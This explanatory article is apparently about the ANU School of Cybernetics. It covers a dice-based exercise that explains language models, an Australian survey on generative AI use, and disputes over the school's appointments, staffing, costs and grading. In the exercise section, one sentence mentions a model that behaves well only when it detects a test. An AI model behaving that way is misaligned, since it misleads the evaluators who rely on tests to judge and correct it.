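The counting corresponds to training and the dice rolls to generating text. Swift has also published printed volumes of counts from whole books. In the *Frankenstein* volume, a comma, "his" or "me" can follow "abandoned". Each is assigned three faces of a ten-sided die, and the reader rolls again on a ten. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *LLMs Unplugged* explains that a model that uses the previous two words produces more coherent text than one that uses a single word, but needs a much thicker book. At another session, participants built models from a poem that Matt Heffernan had brought in both English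 and Luritja, an Aboriginal language, and saw that a model trained on Luritja produces Luritja.

The school describes the difference between the paper grid and GPT-4 as "scale, not sorcery", which is only partly right. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples, so no table of counts could cover long passages. Training a modern language model instead adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model can make sensible predictions even for sentences nobody has written before. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The exercise explains well why a model's answers vary and why they depend on its training text. It can't explain how a model works through a proof, or why one might behave well only when it detects a test. These gaps matter more for some audiences than others. In June 2026 Swift ran the exercise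 for political scientists who wanted to use language models as research instruments, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *LLMs Unplugged for political scientists* (2026).

### How Australians use AI

The school also published *AI Adoption in Australia* (Herrington, Biddle and colleagues, 2026), which reports how many Australians use generative AI. It draws on an October 2025 survey of 3,577 adults, with answers weighted to match the adult population. Three of the four authors, including Jessica Herrington, are from the school, and the fourth, Nicholas Biddle, is from ANU's politics school. The project was a partnership with Google.

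They found that 48.6 per cent of adults had deliberately used generative AI at least once. Men and women were about equally likely to have done so, but there were large differences by age, education and place:

| Group | Had used generative AI |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | More than 70% |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 17.2% |
| Aged 75 and over | 12.3% |
| University degree | 66.7% |
| Did not finish Year 12 | 24.5% |
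| Living in a capital city | 53.2% |
| Living elsewhere | 39.5% |

The ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do Australians use AI?* (2026) found that about 36 per cent of adults viewed AI positively and 29 per cent negatively, with the rest neutral. Almost half wanted an independent watchdog, and eight in ten worried about AI's effect on politics.

Among users, 72 per cent said generative AI saved them time. According to the report's summary, many spent that time on more complex tasks, more work or more creative activities. But the most common answer in the survey was personal time, chosen by 63 per cent of those who saved time, compared with 59 per cent for more complex tasks. A little over half of employed users thought generative AI improved their work. These are people's own estimates, and nobody measured their output. The sample came from an online panel, which people who never go online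 could not have joined, so it may overstate use among older people.

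## The dispute over appointments, staffing and grades

The school recruits from unusually varied backgrounds. Its critics say it has promoted some of those recruits too easily, employs too many academics for its few students and marks the students too generously. Julie Hare reported these criticisms in the Australian Financial Review in 2025, and Woroni had repeated them by that September. Most of the figures come from an anonymous whistleblower and leaked documents, so the two newspapers are not independent sources for them.

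### Who works there

In September 2026 the ANU School of Cybernetics listed 17 staff who could supervise research students: five professors, four associate professors, one senior fellow, six senior lecturers and one lecturer. More than half were associate professors or above. The list leaves out staff who do not supervise, so the mix of grades across the whole school may be different.

At least four of the 17 trained in engineering, computer science or mathematics. The others include a logician, an information systems researcher, a medical anthropologist, an archaeologist, a literary scholar, a design historian and a neuroscientist. Three came mainly from industry or journalism. Brendan Traw spent 25 years at Intel, where he helped create the HDMI standard, Maia Gould worked in communication and strategy, and Andrew Meares was a press photographer. A generous count would add four more who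 combine research with art, design or music, for a total of seven.

The school says it has this mixture because the problems it studies do not fit within one discipline. Engineers can make a delivery robot work, for example, but someone also has to study how pedestrians react to it and who is liable when it hits someone. ANU's research portal describes the school's programmes as extending computer science and engineering with philosophy, history, business strategy and the study of how people use designed objects.

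The job advertisement that closed in September 2026 was more conventional than that description might suggest. ANU wanted a lecturer, senior lecturer or associate professor on the tenure track, which can lead to a permanent post. Candidates needed a strong record of publications, research funding and supervision, and experience of teaching postgraduates. They also had to work across disciplines and with government and industry, and to explain how their expertise related to cybernetics. Policy work, design and public scholarship counted in their favour. The listed criteria did not include a doctorate, and ANU welcomed applicants with non-traditional careers.

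### Professorships without a doctorate

Woroni's *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics* reported that the school had professors with no doctorate, little research and no record of supervising postgraduates. It quoted a member of the Australian Association of University Professors, who expected a professor to have some combination of substantial publications, teaching, postgraduate supervision and standing among other academics. Building such a record typically takes 15 years, but some of the school's staff had become full professors within a few years.

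ANU replied that the appointments had followed all the relevant procedures, which answers a charge of irregularity. But the critics also questioned whether the appointees had done enough to be professors, and a university can follow its procedures and still set the standard too low. On the other hand, a long career outside universities may be good preparation for teaching executives and public servants, which is a large part of the school's work.

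The article named none of the professors. Later coverage centred on Meares, who became a full professor in 2024. Hare reported in *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style* that Meares's highest qualification is a vocational certificate in photography. According to Woroni's summary of Hare's reporting in The Saturday Paper, ANU's promotions committee rejected his application in 2023, mainly because he lacked an academic record, and Bell, then Vice-Chancellor, overturned the decision in June 2024. Senior managers had advised Bell that Meares would be better suited to the separate title of professor in practice, a five-year post without tenure for people with notable careers but without the usual qualifications.

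The investigation into Bell's part in the promotion found the three allegations against her unsubstantiated. ANU had not given Future Campus a statement on that result by late April 2026, so it is unclear how much of the published reports the investigator accepted. Hare's article, which dates from June 2026 or later, mentions Bell's suspension but not the finding. Meares referred Hare's questions to the ANU media office, and Bell's lawyer replied with a legal threat and a copy of an answer that ANU had given to a senator.

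Hare also counts six academics without doctorates and argues that they breach a national rule requiring anyone who teaches a master's degree to hold a doctorate. But the rule, part of Australia's Higher Education Standards Framework, also accepts equivalent academic, professional or practice-based experience. Whether the six qualify depends on how ANU assessed their experience, which its general reply about procedure does not cover.

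### Twenty-eight staff and fifteen students

Woroni compared the school's 28 academic staff with its 15 PhD students and contrasted this with ANU tutorials of 30 or more students. It first called the school's staff-to-student ratio the highest on campus. In January 2026, after ANU asked for a retraction, Woroni kept the article but changed this to "among the highest". The editors apologised for failing to put their claims about scholarships, staff ratios and appointments in context. At the request of college staff, they also noted that the school, like many others, had had substantial budget cuts.

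The ratio leaves out students on the master's programme, the school's main degree, and professionals on short courses. The master's programme takes up to 20 students a year, and a full intake would bring the total to 35 students, or 1.25 for each academic. The comparison with tutorials doesn't work because one academic may teach several tutorials.

The school still has very few students for its size. According to Hare, it had the equivalent of 28.2 full-time students and 18 full-time academics in 2023, or about 1.6 students per academic. The School of Computing, in the same college, had about 1,700 students and 90 academics, or 19 each. Hare's leaked documents show what this meant for the university's budget:

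| School | Students | Revenue | Expenses | Result per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | 28.2 | $258,000 | $7 million | Loss of $228,000 |
| Music | 138 | $3 million | $6 million | Loss of $22,000 |
| Computing | 1,700 | $60 million | $35 million | Surplus of $15,000 |

The loss per student overstates the cost of teaching because it includes all of the school's expenses, including research and public events. A new school also has to hire staff before it can fill its courses. But the gap is too large for either point to explain, and it mattered more once Bell, as Vice-Chancellor, was seeking savings from schools that lost far less per student. A former senior academic told Hare that universities often use profitable courses to support others that are academically or strategically important. By that reasoning, cybernetics would have to be important enough to justify a subsidy per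 student ten times as large as the one for music.

Scholarships help explain the low revenue. Woroni first reported that whole cohorts were on tax-free scholarships of $34,000, then amended this to "most students". ANU declined to tell Hare how many students had scholarships or what they were worth, and said only that the money generally came from industry and general revenue.

ANU and the whistleblower also seem to disagree about the cuts. The university told Senator David Pocock that the school had made the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college, which included reducing headcount by about 30 per cent. According to the whistleblower's data, academic staff rose from 18 to 22 full-time equivalents between 2023 and September 2025, while other staff fell from 20 to 8, a combined fall of 21 per cent, from 38 to 30. Both accounts could be right, because headcount and full-time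 equivalents differ when people work part-time, and the two may cover different dates. If so, the school shrank, but the cuts fell on its administrators and support staff. Over the same period, the School of Computing lost almost a quarter of its academics.

### How much research?

Woroni also reported that the school produced little research, but it gave no count of publications and included no reply from ANU on this point. However, the Financial Review had already named the school a finalist in the research and education category of its AI awards in June 2025, according to the school's *AFR AI Awards Finalist* (2025).

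The school's first two doctoral students graduated after the criticism. ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026) names them as Ruster and Ned Cooper. Cooper, who had worked in law and technology infrastructure, wrote his thesis on *Re-imagining Participation in Machine Learning Research and Development*. He spent time at Google during his research and now has a postdoctoral post at Cornell University. Ruster started her doctorate in 2021, the year the school opened, so the lack of graduates before 2026 is better explained by the school's age than by low productivity.

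Both had first taken the school's own master's degree. The original Woroni article treated this progression as a threat to academic independence, citing a review in which only 17 per cent of students went on to further study at the same institution. The amended version drops the point. The school would naturally draw doctoral students from its own graduates because it offers what Woroni calls the world's only Master of Applied Cybernetics, but doing so makes outside examiners more important.

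Recent publications on ANU's research portal include a peer-reviewed conference version of Daniell and Ruster's study of OpenAI's safety policy, a 2026 article in the journal *Technology in Society*, and a paper on adolescent health in *The Lancet Child and Adolescent Health*. The last is by a very large international collaboration, so it is weak evidence of the school's own research. A fair test would count publications per full-time academic each year, leave out work that staff finished before they joined, and compare the result with schools of similar age and mix of disciplines. Books, exhibitions and software would need to be assessed separately, because a count of journal articles would miss much of what artists and designers produce.

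### Ninety-one per cent high distinctions

A high distinction is the top grade at ANU, for a mark of 80 or more out of 100. According to the whistleblower, 91 per cent of the grades the school awarded from 2019 to 2024 were high distinctions, 7 per cent were distinctions and 2 per cent were credits. Nobody failed or received a bare pass. In 2019 all 16 students in the first cohort, each on a $50,000 scholarship, received high distinctions.

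ANU told Woroni that small cohorts "often have higher grades". Size alone would not raise grades. In a small class, the share of top grades should vary more from year to year, but the highs and lows should largely cancel out over six years. With 16 to 20 students taking four subjects each year, the school would have awarded roughly 400 grades, too many for luck to explain the result. ANU's explanation holds only if small cohorts have something else in common, such as selective admission or more help from teachers.

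Woroni's argument that marks typically follow a bell curve is also weak. A bell curve might be reasonable to expect in a large first-year class, but not among a few experienced professionals whom the school chose from its applicants. If teachers mark against a fixed standard, everyone who meets it should get the grade.

The share of high distinctions does not show whether students are good or markers are generous. Suppose two schools each have 20 students and award 18 high distinctions, or 90 per cent. In the first, because admission was strict, 18 students produce work that any examiner would mark above 80. In the second, only eight students have reached that level, and a lenient examiner has given ten more students marks above 80.

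A struggling student who withdraws before the end of a subject may never receive a failing grade, which further complicates the figures. Hare reports that 89 of the 121 people who had enrolled in the master's degree since 2019 had graduated, and calls this a dropout rate of 30 per cent. But the 32 who had not graduated make up 26 per cent, and some of them may still be studying. Hare also reports that 15 students were enrolled that semester and another eight were active but not enrolled. If the 121 includes those 23, nine people had dropped out.

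Claire Fenwicke, the editor of the news site Region Canberra, asked ANU under freedom of information law for communications about whether its academic board would investigate the marking (Fenwicke, 2025, *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board*). She also asked for student, staff and scholarship numbers. ANU found about 2,500 pages that might be relevant and told her in November 2025 that it intended to refuse unless she narrowed the request. Christensen (2025) estimated in *Freedom Of Information Request 202500201* that the first check alone would take at least 480 hours at five minutes a page, though 2,500 pages at that rate would take about 208. Fenwicke did not reply within 14 days, so ANU treated the request as withdrawn.

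The national regulator, TEQSA, had also asked to discuss the school with the university. Its letter of 30 June 2025, *ANU Notice of Compliance Assessment* (2025), lists the school among several specific concerns, but is more broadly about ANU's governance. The assessment ended in September 2026 with conditions on ANU's registration. The conditions described in Times Higher Education's *Conditions placed on Australian National University registration* (2026) concern the university's governing council and integrity mechanisms, and would not settle whether the marking was fair.

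The most useful evidence would be a blind re-marking. Examiners from outside ANU would mark a sample of old assignments without seeing the original grades, mixed with work from another small, selective master's degree. If their marks for the cybernetics work also clustered above 80, selective admission or good teaching would be the likelier explanation for the high grades. If their marks fell well below the originals for cybernetics but not for the other degree, lenient marking would be likelier. ANU could also release the number of applicants for each place, the students' grades in their earlier degrees, and the original numerical marks, which would show whether results were bunched at exactly 80 or spread up to 95.

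Hare has since reported the whistleblower's further allegation that someone changed marks months after the school posted them. Appeals and late assignments can legitimately lead to such changes. An audit log listing the date, direction, reason and approver for each change would show whether they explain the alleged changes.
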